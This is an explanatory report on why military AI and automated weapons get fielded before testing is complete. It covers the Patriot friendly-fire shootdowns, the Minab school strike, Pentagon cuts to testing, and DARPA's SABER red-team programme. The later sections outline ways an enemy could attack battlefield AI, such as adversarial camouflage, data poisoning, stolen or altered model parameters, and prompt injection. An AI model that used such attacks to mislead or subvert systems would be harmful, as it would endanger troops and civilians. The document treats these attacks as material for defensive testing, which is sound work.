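In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in separate incidents, which are the best-documented failures of automation in recent wars. Earlier tests had shown that the system could misclassify what it tracked, but the US Army had neither fully corrected the problem nor taught its crews about it.

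### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based radar and missile system. Its software tracks objects in the air, classifies them and recommends which ones to engage. In 2003 the software compared each object's flight path and other characteristics with rules that engineers had written. It used no trained model, but its crews, like the users of one, had to decide whether to believe the label on the screen.

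On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. The battery sent the aircraft a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

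The RAF's inquiry listed eight contributory factors, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The software's rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Once the aircraft failed to answer the challenge, its ordinary descent matched those rules. The inquiry board thought engineers should have written much narrower rules based on the known threat from Iraq.

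The Tornado's IFF had passed a check before the engines started. It probably lost power later without triggering a cockpit warning, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for a failed IFF. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of challenge. The board counted the missing codes as a factor, although they would have made no difference if the power failure stopped the Tornado from answering either type.

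The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the friendly aircraft around them.

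US Central Command's investigation blamed the failed IFF and concluded that the crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it also examined why the rules let them fire on a friendly aircraft, so its findings are more useful for preventing a repeat.

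Eleven days later, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the jet's path as a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) notes that Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary, which did not explain how anyone could mistake a plane for a much faster missile.

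Agreement between separate observers is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Both batteries used the same type of radar and software, so whatever caused the first error may well have caused the second.

### What the Army already knew

US Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign, and none of the nine caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

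Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,500, although many of those flights may never have come near a Patriot. By the formula in the previous section, testers would need about 61,400 error-free friendly flights to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was lower than this. But real missiles were so rare that the two errors made up 18 per cent of the 11 US Patriot engagements.

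Testers had found the weakness with far fewer sorties. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later versions, and operators were not warned about it in training. The Army assumed that crews would make up for the software's errors, but never tested whether they could. Many training exercises had also shown that the IFF performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

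After the shootdowns, the Army rewrote parts of the software and added a coordination centre to give commanders a better picture of the airspace. Crews trained on the new version until the summer of 2006. Hawley says friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent in the operational test that followed, but he gives no count. The crews had again trained poorly, which made it hard to judge how much the new software and the centre helped. The formal request to release the software mostly left these problems out.

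### A missile detector on a new sensor

A trained model can fail in the same way when its data changes. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program worked well in ideal conditions. The Air Force first gave it data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the Air Force switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right only about 25 per cent of the time.

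The 90 per cent in the title was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a measured accuracy. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change caused the errors.

The false confidence is worse than the low accuracy because it makes the alarm threshold described in the first section ineffective. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, that threshold is 0.9. A program that reports 0.9 confidence in answers that are right a quarter of the time would meet it, and three out of four weapons fired based on those answers would go to the wrong place. This was an experiment, so nobody was harmed.

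Testing the program on ten labelled pictures from the second sensor would probably have exposed the problem. A program that is right 90 per cent of the time gets five or fewer out of ten right in only about one test in 600, while one that is right 25 per cent of the time does that badly in 98 per cent of tests. It is harder to know before a war which sensors, angles and targets to test.

### Drone boats off California

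During a US Navy test in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, David Jeans of Reuters reported that August. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention.

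A person with direct knowledge of both accidents attributed them to human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. In April the Navy's drone-boat office had praised a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's boats, but such a demonstration is weak evidence of what happens when boats and programs from several companies operate together.

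The Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Trials are supposed to find faults, and these two found serious ones with little harm to people and no enemy present. But that argument is weaker when production goes ahead before the results are in. By August the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month.

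### The school at Minab

The Pentagon has not yet published its investigation of the Minab school strike, so most of what is known about AI's part comes from unnamed officials. Those who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) described a series of preventable mistakes. They said more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, while other reports put the total at over 170.

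The error began with an old US intelligence record that listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground by 2018. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the military's main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

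Staff fed the uncorrected record into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials blamed over-reliance on the software and did not describe a model misidentifying the school in an image. They could not explain why some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, at a time when the White House wanted an overwhelming first attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

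Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. The staff had expected such a check, but the company had apparently not built it before the strike. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

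An earlier Los Angeles Times report, which The Decoder summarises, identified the missed note and the unconnected databases as the two central failures. Both failures would have existed without AI. The two accounts are compatible if the old record caused the error and misplaced trust in Maven removed a chance to catch it. But both accounts depend on people who may want to shift the blame, either to the software, which would help the officials who approved the list, or to the data, which would help Palantir.

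United Nations investigators, without waiting for the Pentagon, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they made the same war crime finding about a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. Critics have blamed over-reliance on AI for civilian deaths in the wider campaign, according to the Arms Control Association, but Maven's wide use doesn't establish that it contributed to any particular death.

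The full investigation might settle some of this. Officials told reporters it had been nearly complete for months, but in October 2026 advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress have draft provisions that would force the report's release.

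### Do people catch the errors?

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its performance justifies. Hawley sees it in the Patriot crews but blames their superiors more, because the Army put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and drilled them in routines when their job had become supervising a machine and deciding when to overrule it. He says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the RAF inquiry says they had about a minute. The two estimates may start from different moments, but by either one the crew had little time to question what the screen showed.

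Targeting staff usually have more time, but they face a different problem. Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A reviewer who approves them all is right 99 per cent of the time and will probably feel that the system deserves trust, despite having approved ten wrong targets. A high rate of agreement between people and software therefore doesn't show whether anyone is checking the targets.

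If it takes 15 minutes to find a recent image of a site and compare it with the record, checking 1,000 targets takes 250 hours. Before Hegseth's cuts, Central Command had ten people whose job was to reduce civilian harm, and they could have split the work at 25 hours each. The one person left after the cuts would have needed about three weeks of 12-hour days. The Los Angeles Times reports that nobody from any civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had not involved the teams in the planning. Officials were unsure whether such a review would have raised questions about the school.

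Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all look at the same information. If each reviewer misses a wrong target with probability *m*, and *n* reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is *m*ⁿ. With three reviewers and *m* at 20 per cent, it is 0.8 per cent. But if there is also a probability *c* that their shared record hides the error from everyone, the chance becomes

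*c* + (1 − *c*) · *m*ⁿ.

With *c* at only 10 per cent, this is 10.7 per cent, and even a hundred reviewers could not bring it below 10. According to The Decoder, the building in Minab went through several reviews without anyone updating the database, and the images were reportedly seven years old. Similarly, the operators who shot down the F/A-18 could each confirm only what another Patriot unit had reported. A second opinion is much more useful when it draws on a different source. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person checking any mismatch.

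Commanders can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. It's unclear whether Central Command used it before the strikes. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Which failures would better testing have prevented?

| Case | What earlier tests had shown | What would probably have helped most |
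|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Misclassified tracks and unreliable IFF | Repairs, crew training and an IFF check in flight |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Misclassified tracks | Repairs and a check from a different sensor |
| Air Force detector, 2021 | Good results in ideal conditions | Early tests on other sensors and angles |
| Drone boats, 2025 | A successful software demonstration | Tests of all the software together |
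| Minab school, 2026 | Nothing public on stale records | Linked databases and a fresh look at each site |

The case for more testing is strongest for the detector and the boats, whose faults appeared as soon as someone tried less convenient conditions. For Patriot, another test of the same kind would mostly have repeated warnings the Army had already neglected. The Army had not tested its assumption that crews could correct the software when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Hawley found that testers treated operators' performance as secondary and often measured it by questionnaire, although operators new to a system may not know what they are missing. The commander who reviewed the RAF's inquiry recommended a procedural remedy, requiring every aircraft to answer an IFF challenge after take-off.

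A test of how well Maven's models recognise objects would have missed the problem at Minab, because the error was in the record. Central Command could instead have rehearsed the whole process with a few outdated sites planted in the list and counted how many reached the final stage. If any had gone through without a warning, the staff would have learned before the war that Maven was not checking the age of its intelligence.

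## Why are AI systems fielded before testing is complete?

Armed forces field AI systems before testing is complete mainly because their leaders think delay is more dangerous than incomplete testing. US law makes this easier because its strictest testing rules apply only to major programmes. The Pentagon has also made cuts to the office that oversees operational testing, although some of the pressure on testing began long before the present leadership took over.

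### The case for speed

In an AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth did not define the term or estimate either risk.

Major US weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything, according to a GAO review that MeriTalk reported in July 2026, while AI companies replace their best models every few months. In a November 2025 speech quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the Pentagon buys something that doesn't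 work, and operational risk is the chance that troops die or lose a battle, for instance because they lacked equipment they needed. If an enemy may attack this year, a detector that finds half of its launchers could be more useful than a better one that arrives in 2030.

Many people outside Hegseth's circle accept part of this argument. Congress reoriented military purchasing law towards speed in its defence act for fiscal 2026, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the year's military operations had exposed slowness in buying new technology. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) criticise the Pentagon for neglecting its capacity to evaluate AI, but agree that it was right to remove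 many of the old barriers.

The best example of improving weapons in combat is Ukraine, which retrains its drones as Russia repaints its trucks. If a Ukrainian drone maker spent a year on formal tests, Russia could repaint its trucks in that time and make the results out of date. Hegseth wants a similar cycle, in which operators receive AI tools early, report problems within days and get updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

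### New models within 30 days

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also made this a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy. The order doesn't require the Pentagon to deploy every new model, but officials will probably treat the 30 days as a deadline because the office must report deployment speed to senior leaders every month for seven priority projects.

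The strategy's metrics add to this pressure. Hegseth asked for figures on each system's deployment speed, update cycle length, usage and effect on missions. Usage and effect on missions will largely decide which systems get more money. He did not ask how many faults testers had found or repaired, so project managers gain little from looking for them.

Thirty days is very little time to test each model when there are so many. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that its testing capacity did not grow to match. If each company releases a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 models a year. With 30 days for each, they would be testing between two and three at any time. They also lack special procedures for generative models, because the Pentagon's manual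 on testing AI excludes them.

A single general score for each model would not be enough, because reliability varies greatly between tasks. On HalluLens, a benchmark cited by Kane and Chaudhry that measures how often models invent answers, leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now out of date, but testers would still need to evaluate a new one on the military task itself.

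Rushing a model into the field can also slow its adoption. Troops come to distrust a system when nobody can tell them how it fails, and they stop using it. Special operators in Somalia disconnected Project Maven's first software for this reason.

### The waiver board

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Pentagon's research chief and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted "blockers" eliminated. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he seems to regard some testing rules as obstacles in themselves, in addition to whatever delays the tests, such as a queue for a test range. In a speech that month, he called the board's staff a "SWAT team" and said the Pentagon now treated such barriers as operational risks, according to Lopez's *War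 Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board cannot waive the older laws that require operational and live-fire tests of major programmes such as tanks and aircraft. But the detailed rules for AI, including those on independent test images and simulated data poisoning, come from a Pentagon manual, so the board could apparently waive the rules that deal specifically with attacks on trained models.

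Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress, although the Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed what the board has waived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has weakened testing or mostly removed paperwork.

### Rapid acquisition routes

The middle tier of acquisition is a set of faster procedures for developing and buying weapons, intended to deliver something usable within five years. Programmes on this route fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate, though the office can choose to oversee them. It received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. As of February 2026, it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Defense News.

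Some of the office's staff warned the GAO that the armed services could use the rapid routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but they did not accuse any particular programme of doing so. The services also have a legitimate reason to choose these routes, because the usual process takes so long.

However, the rapid routes have often failed to deliver systems quickly. The GAO review reported by MeriTalk examined eight current middle-tier programmes in detail and found immature technology in seven. Nine programmes that entered the route since 2018 with several immature technologies had made limited progress in developing them. Some middle-tier programmes ended without producing anything the Pentagon could field. Testing was probably not the main cause of delay in these programmes, so skipping it would not have helped much. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO that technologies should either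 be mature before a programme starts on a rapid route or be developed separately.

### Memorandum 11

President Trump backed the push for speed in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed in June 2026. He called for national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay" and gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt new models from several companies.

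The 30-day figure for deploying new models comes from Hegseth's strategy. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the requirement to Trump, but his memorandum contains no such deadline. They are partly right that nobody is clearly responsible for making sure the models are reliable. Trump ordered standard test methods, but he did not name an office to carry out the tests or fund them. He also asked for plans for an AI test range, but only if Congress pays for it.

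### Fewer testers

Hegseth ordered the cuts to DOT&E in a memorandum of 27 May 2025. He allowed the office 30 civilian posts, down from 126, and ended its contractor support within seven days. He argued in the memorandum, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, about four-fifths of the roughly $377 million the office had cost annually, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

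The GAO examined the results in a review published on 30 June 2026. The table uses the GAO's figures as reported by Defense News, and the last row is the second row divided by the first.

| | Before the cuts | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 | 45, after a low of 30 |
| Programmes overseen | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The comparison is rough because the post counts include administrative staff and only 106 of the 126 earlier posts were filled. The earlier workload was 2.5 programmes per person if only filled posts are counted. By either count, each remaining employee had at least 50% more programmes to cover, with less help from contractors.

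The office dropped some of the 92 programmes for reasons other than the cuts. Some had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. Other counts differ: POGO, a group that monitors government spending, says the list fell from 251 programmes to 152, and Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the removals. By every count, the list shrank by at least a third.

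The loss of expertise may matter more than the number of posts lost. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff reported that they now had to assess weapons in areas they did not know well, and pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, the field that covers jamming. The end of contractor support also cut off access to test data for about two months, because the contractor ran the system that stored it.

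Hegseth's cuts weakened some parts of the office more than others. The office closed one directorate for networks, space and missile defence and another that covered emerging technologies, probably including AI. But it created new units for cyber and space and staffed them faster than most of the others. It may therefore be better prepared to judge an attack on a weapon's network than one on its radio link.

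The GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with unrecorded faults. It did not identify a weapon for which this had happened. This is only slightly reassuring, because an audit of the testers is unlikely to find faults that they missed. However, much of the warning comes from employees whose office had lost most of its staff, and they had an obvious interest in stressing the danger.

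DOT&E produced an annual report for fiscal 2025, even though Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, had doubted that 30 people could complete all its duties, especially the report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024. The new report's publication doesn't show that the testing behind it was as thorough as before.

Outsiders now have more trouble checking the results of weapons tests. On 30 July 2026, the office removed public links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO. A Pentagon official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of US weaknesses (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Language models do make such work easier, but foreign intelligence services had years to download the old reports, and POGO could still open the files at their old addresses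 in mid-August. Removing the links will probably hinder public scrutiny of future problems more than China's study of past ones.

### The next defence act

Congress has not reversed the cuts, and its plans for fiscal 2027 favour both faster deployment and better reporting of failures. The House committee's bill would create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the version the full House passed on 22 July would also set up a programme to record and investigate AI incidents and vulnerabilities. These records could help establish how often early fielding causes problems, but only after troops have encountered them.

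The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a system for deploying AI agents across the Pentagon and a single process for approving software security in all the military services (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). A single process could save time without removing any tests, because one service could accept another's results.

Neither version had become law by mid-November 2026. The Senate failed to open debate in July, and the midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised much closer oversight of the Pentagon.

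### Causes older than 2025

The Pentagon was fielding weapons that hadn't finished testing long before Hegseth arrived. The US Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in July 2015, but the jet did not finish its initial operational test until September 2023. The last trials needed a simulator that took years longer to build than planned.

Testing usually comes at the end of a programme, so any earlier delay, such as one caused by a late change in requirements, leaves less time for it. For example, if a five-year programme reserves its last 12 months for tests, and a change in requirements halfway through adds eight months to development, the testers have only four months left unless someone moves the fielding date. Officials have a reason to shorten the tests instead, because moving the date is embarrassing and a shorter test attracts little attention.

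Trump's request for an AI test range suggests that the Pentagon lacks the test facilities it needs. The Pentagon was also short of staff before the 2025 cuts. Its working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times. That gap began before Hegseth took office and lasted well into his tenure. Officials told the GAO that the small division running the council had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

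**Vendors' control of data.** Testers cannot make a white-box attack on a model if the contractor withholds its parameters, and the Pentagon may have signed the contract before any tester asked for them. In his strategy, Hegseth sensibly addressed part of this problem by ordering programme managers to buy AI systems whose connections are documented well enough for another company to work on them without the main contractor's help. Trump also told agencies to ensure that companies cannot substantially change an AI system without the government's approval. Otherwise, a company that runs a model on its own servers could replace the version that testers had examined.

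AI software can change faster than it can be tested. If a full test takes six months and a new version arrives every three, two newer versions are available by the time the testers finish, and troops may no longer use the one that was tested. A commander choosing between an old, tested version and a new, untested one can reasonably prefer the new one, particularly if it fixes a known fault.

### Israel, NATO and China

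*'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, describes a very short wartime test of Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Israeli officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the program's results and judged about 90 per cent correct, and the army then approved its wide use. The program reportedly marked up to 37,000 people, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean that up to 3,700 were marked by mistake. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and called the system a database for comparing intelligence.

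If the officers' account is correct, the army knew roughly how often the program erred and chose to use it anyway. A longer test of the same kind would have changed little, because a random check of 400 results can measure a 90 per cent accuracy rate to within about three percentage points. Commanders would still have had to decide how many errors to accept.

NATO moved quickly in peacetime. In March 2025, six months after setting out its requirements, it bought its own version of the Maven Smart System and planned to start using it within about 30 days. NATO called this one of the fastest purchases in its history. American forces had already used the software for years, which reduced the risk. But NATO's networks, data and users are different, so American experience was not enough to establish how well the system would work there.

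Hegseth's case also assumes that the United States is in a close race, chiefly with China. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles and found that Chinese defence experts worried about their own army's technical problems with AI. Their worries weaken the claim that any delay would be disastrous, but do not refute it. Experts in every country have reasons to stress problems when they want more money, and Chinese AI has improved considerably since those articles were written.

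### When early fielding teaches more than it costs

Troops can find rare faults that no affordable test would reveal, because they use a system so often. If a fault causes one failure in 1,000 uses, a test of 299 trials has only a 26 per cent chance of revealing it. Troops who use the system 100 times a day have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it within a month.

But somebody has to notice the failure. If users recognise only one failure in ten, the chance of discovering the fault in that month falls back to 26 per cent, no better than the test. A drone crew can often see on video whether the drone hit its target, but an analyst who receives a false summary, or a map that omits a launcher the detector missed, may never learn of the error.

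The harm done when a flaw is discovered in the field also matters. When a small drone misses a truck, its crew loses the drone and perhaps an opportunity. The M16 rifle, which POGO cites as a weapon issued to US troops without adequate testing, failed in combat. Soldiers discovered the problem quickly, but some did so during firefights. Project Maven's first models fell somewhere between these cases because they made many errors, but their output went to people rather than directly to weapons.

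Engineers must then be able to fix the fault quickly. Ukraine can retrain a drone's model on new pictures of trucks. The US Army, however, knew for years that Patriot misclassified aircraft and had not fully corrected the problem by 2003. Early fielding therefore makes most sense for cheap systems that fail visibly, do limited damage when they make mistakes, and have makers who respond quickly. The argument is much weaker for software that ranks targets for a whole campaign.

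Hegseth distinguishes acquisition risk from operational risk, but accepting more acquisition risk can increase operational risk. A fault that is still in a weapon when it leaves the test range becomes an operational risk once troops depend on the weapon.

### What if the enemy saves an exploit?

An exploit is a way to take advantage of a particular fault. If an enemy finds one and saves it for a major war, ordinary use will not reveal it. A detector could work perfectly for five years because nobody had yet shown it the pattern that defeats it.

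Countries have held back such tricks before. By 1942, British scientists had developed strips of foil that could fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Britain did not use them at first for fear that Germany would copy them, and only deployed them over Hamburg in July 1943. The foil badly confused the German defences, and the British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, far fewer than usual. Germany had discovered the same weakness in its own trials but kept it so secret that its radar crews were unprepared.

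The closest modern evidence comes from ordinary hacking. In February 2024, US security agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into American infrastructure networks and was keeping its access for possible use in a major crisis. Nobody has publicly reported an army holding attacks on military AI in reserve in the same way, but an army that did so would try hard to hide it.

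Ukraine's experience is a poor guide to the danger that an enemy will save an exploit for a major war. Russia is already fighting one and gains little by holding back a camouflage pattern that works today, so Ukraine learns about Russian tricks quickly. The United States mostly uses its weapons against weaker enemies while China and Russia watch. Success against weaker enemies can be misleading even when no one is hiding an exploit. US forces first fired the Excalibur artillery shell in Iraq in 2007 and used it for years against enemies who could not seriously jam it, but in Ukraine its accuracy collapsed within months.

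A simple calculation can compare the gain from early fielding with this danger. If officials field a system without testing it against a clever enemy, the expected loss is

*w* · *e* · *d* · *H*,

where *w* is the chance that a major war begins before anyone finds and repairs the fault, *e* the chance that the enemy has an exploit, *d* the chance that testers would have found the fault, and *H* the damage if the enemy uses the exploit.

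Suppose fielding the system six months early is worth 6 units, *H* is 200, *e* is 50 per cent and *d* is 40 per cent. A war would then add an expected loss of 40 units. If the chance of war in any six months is 2 per cent, and testers finish testing and engineers repair the fault within the first six months, the expected loss is 0.8 units, so early fielding is worthwhile. But if nobody tests the system after fielding, the fault could remain for years. Over five years, the chance of war is about 18 per cent and the expected loss is 7.3 units, which is more than the 6 gained by fielding early.

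These numbers are invented, and anyone who thinks war is less likely, or the early benefit larger, will get a different answer. But the calculation treats early fielding and cuts to testing staff as separate decisions, which the Pentagon has combined. The need for speed may justify giving troops a system while testing continues, but it does not justify the cuts, because early fielding is safest when testers can find a hidden fault before a war begins.

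The best reply to this objection is that frequent model updates may break an exploit. The clothing pattern optimised against YOLOv8, for example, mostly failed against the next version. If each monthly update has a 30 per cent chance of breaking an exploit, the exploit has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving a year. If each update has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it, its chance of surviving the year is more than half. Retraining will probably break many camouflage patterns, but it will not revoke a stolen login, fix a fault in the surrounding software or remove the basic weakness behind prompt injection.

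Fielding a system widely increases the possible damage, *H*. If only one crew has a faulty detector, the enemy can exploit it once or twice before others learn of the problem, but if every unit depends on the same model, the enemy can use the exploit everywhere on the first day. The spread of Maven and of the Army's NGC2 platform brings US forces closer to that kind of dependence.

In this calculation, longer testing gains almost nothing if testers have almost no chance of finding the enemy's exploit, because *d* is then close to zero. Another six months of flights over clearly visible trucks, for example, would delay the system without making it much safer against an enemy who is looking for its weaknesses.

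## How can testers act as the enemy would?

Testers can act as an enemy would by forming a red team and letting it interfere with anything a real enemy could reach. When the target is an AI-enabled system, the team may not need to break into computers, as it would in a network penetration test. It can paint a truck, send false navigation signals, plant pictures in the training data, alter the model file, or combine these methods.

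The team also has to measure an attack's effect on the mission, such as how many vehicles reach the front undetected, because the detector's score per pass can mislead. Suppose a netting pattern lowers the share of vehicles a detector finds on each pass from 90 per cent to 60. If the drone passes each vehicle three times and its misses are independent, it still finds 94 per cent of them, and the crew may hardly notice the attack. If the netting hides the same vehicles on every pass, the drone finds only 60 per cent, even though the detector's score per pass is the same.

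### Why DARPA started SABER

In March 2025, DARPA opened the main US programme for this work, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It aims to build a red team that the rest of the Pentagon can copy. The security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems in real operations "remain largely unknown", according to the programme's web page, *SABER*.

DARPA's solicitation to companies, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory experiments have not settled how well attacks would work in the field. Researchers usually gave the attacker the model's parameters and full control of its input, which a real enemy would rarely have. DARPA therefore treats the published success rates as an upper limit. That may be true for the attacks tested, but an enemy could still devise a more effective one.

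Nathaniel Bastian (2025), the Army officer who manages SABER, compared AI testing with ordinary cybersecurity testing in slides of the same title. The Pentagon tests cybersecurity in six stages, and in the last, a red team attacks while troops try to carry out a mission. AI testers had reached only the third stage and were looking for faults in isolation. The Pentagon had no test range for attacks on AI, no adequate tools and no proper guidelines for certifying a red team. By his account, testers therefore could not properly carry out the simulated attacks that the Pentagon's manual had required since December 2024.

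His slides mark eight places where an attacker could interfere, including the scene in front of the sensors, the data store, the model and the feed that supplies the model with pictures. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he argued that earlier work had focused too much on the model.

SABER counts an attack only if it works through the AI, as these examples for a self-driving vehicle show.

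| Attack | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A patch beside the track misleads the cameras | Yes |
| A hacker steals the parameters to design a better patch | Yes |
| A hacker alters the parameters, and the vehicle steers wrongly | Yes |
| A hacker takes over the steering directly | No |
| A hacker attacks the vehicle's command post | No |

DARPA told bidders in the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that an attack can succeed even when the model's answer is correct, as long as the attack disrupts the mission through a weakness in the software that uses that answer. For instance, an enemy could scatter so many crates across a track that the detector labels each one correctly but the route planner can't keep up.

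These limits keep the research focused, since other teams already test ordinary hacking. But an enemy will use whichever attack is easiest, so an army deciding whether to field the vehicle needs the results of both kinds of test.

### How the exercises work

The programme has two exercises, one on a self-driving off-road vehicle and the other on a small drone with rotors that flies reconnaissance or strike missions. The vehicle will probably have cameras, a thermal sensor, satellite navigation, lidar and radar, so when the red team fools one sensor, it has to consider what the others detect. The drone will probably have only cameras and perhaps a thermal sensor. DARPA chose the pair because they differ in viewpoint, movement and sensors. It expects methods that work on both to work on new systems too, but two systems are a narrow basis for that expectation.

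DARPA left generative models out of SABER, as the Pentagon's testing manual also does. SABER will therefore produce no evidence on how well a language model in a targeting cell resists planted instructions. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry already red-teams language models but pays little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

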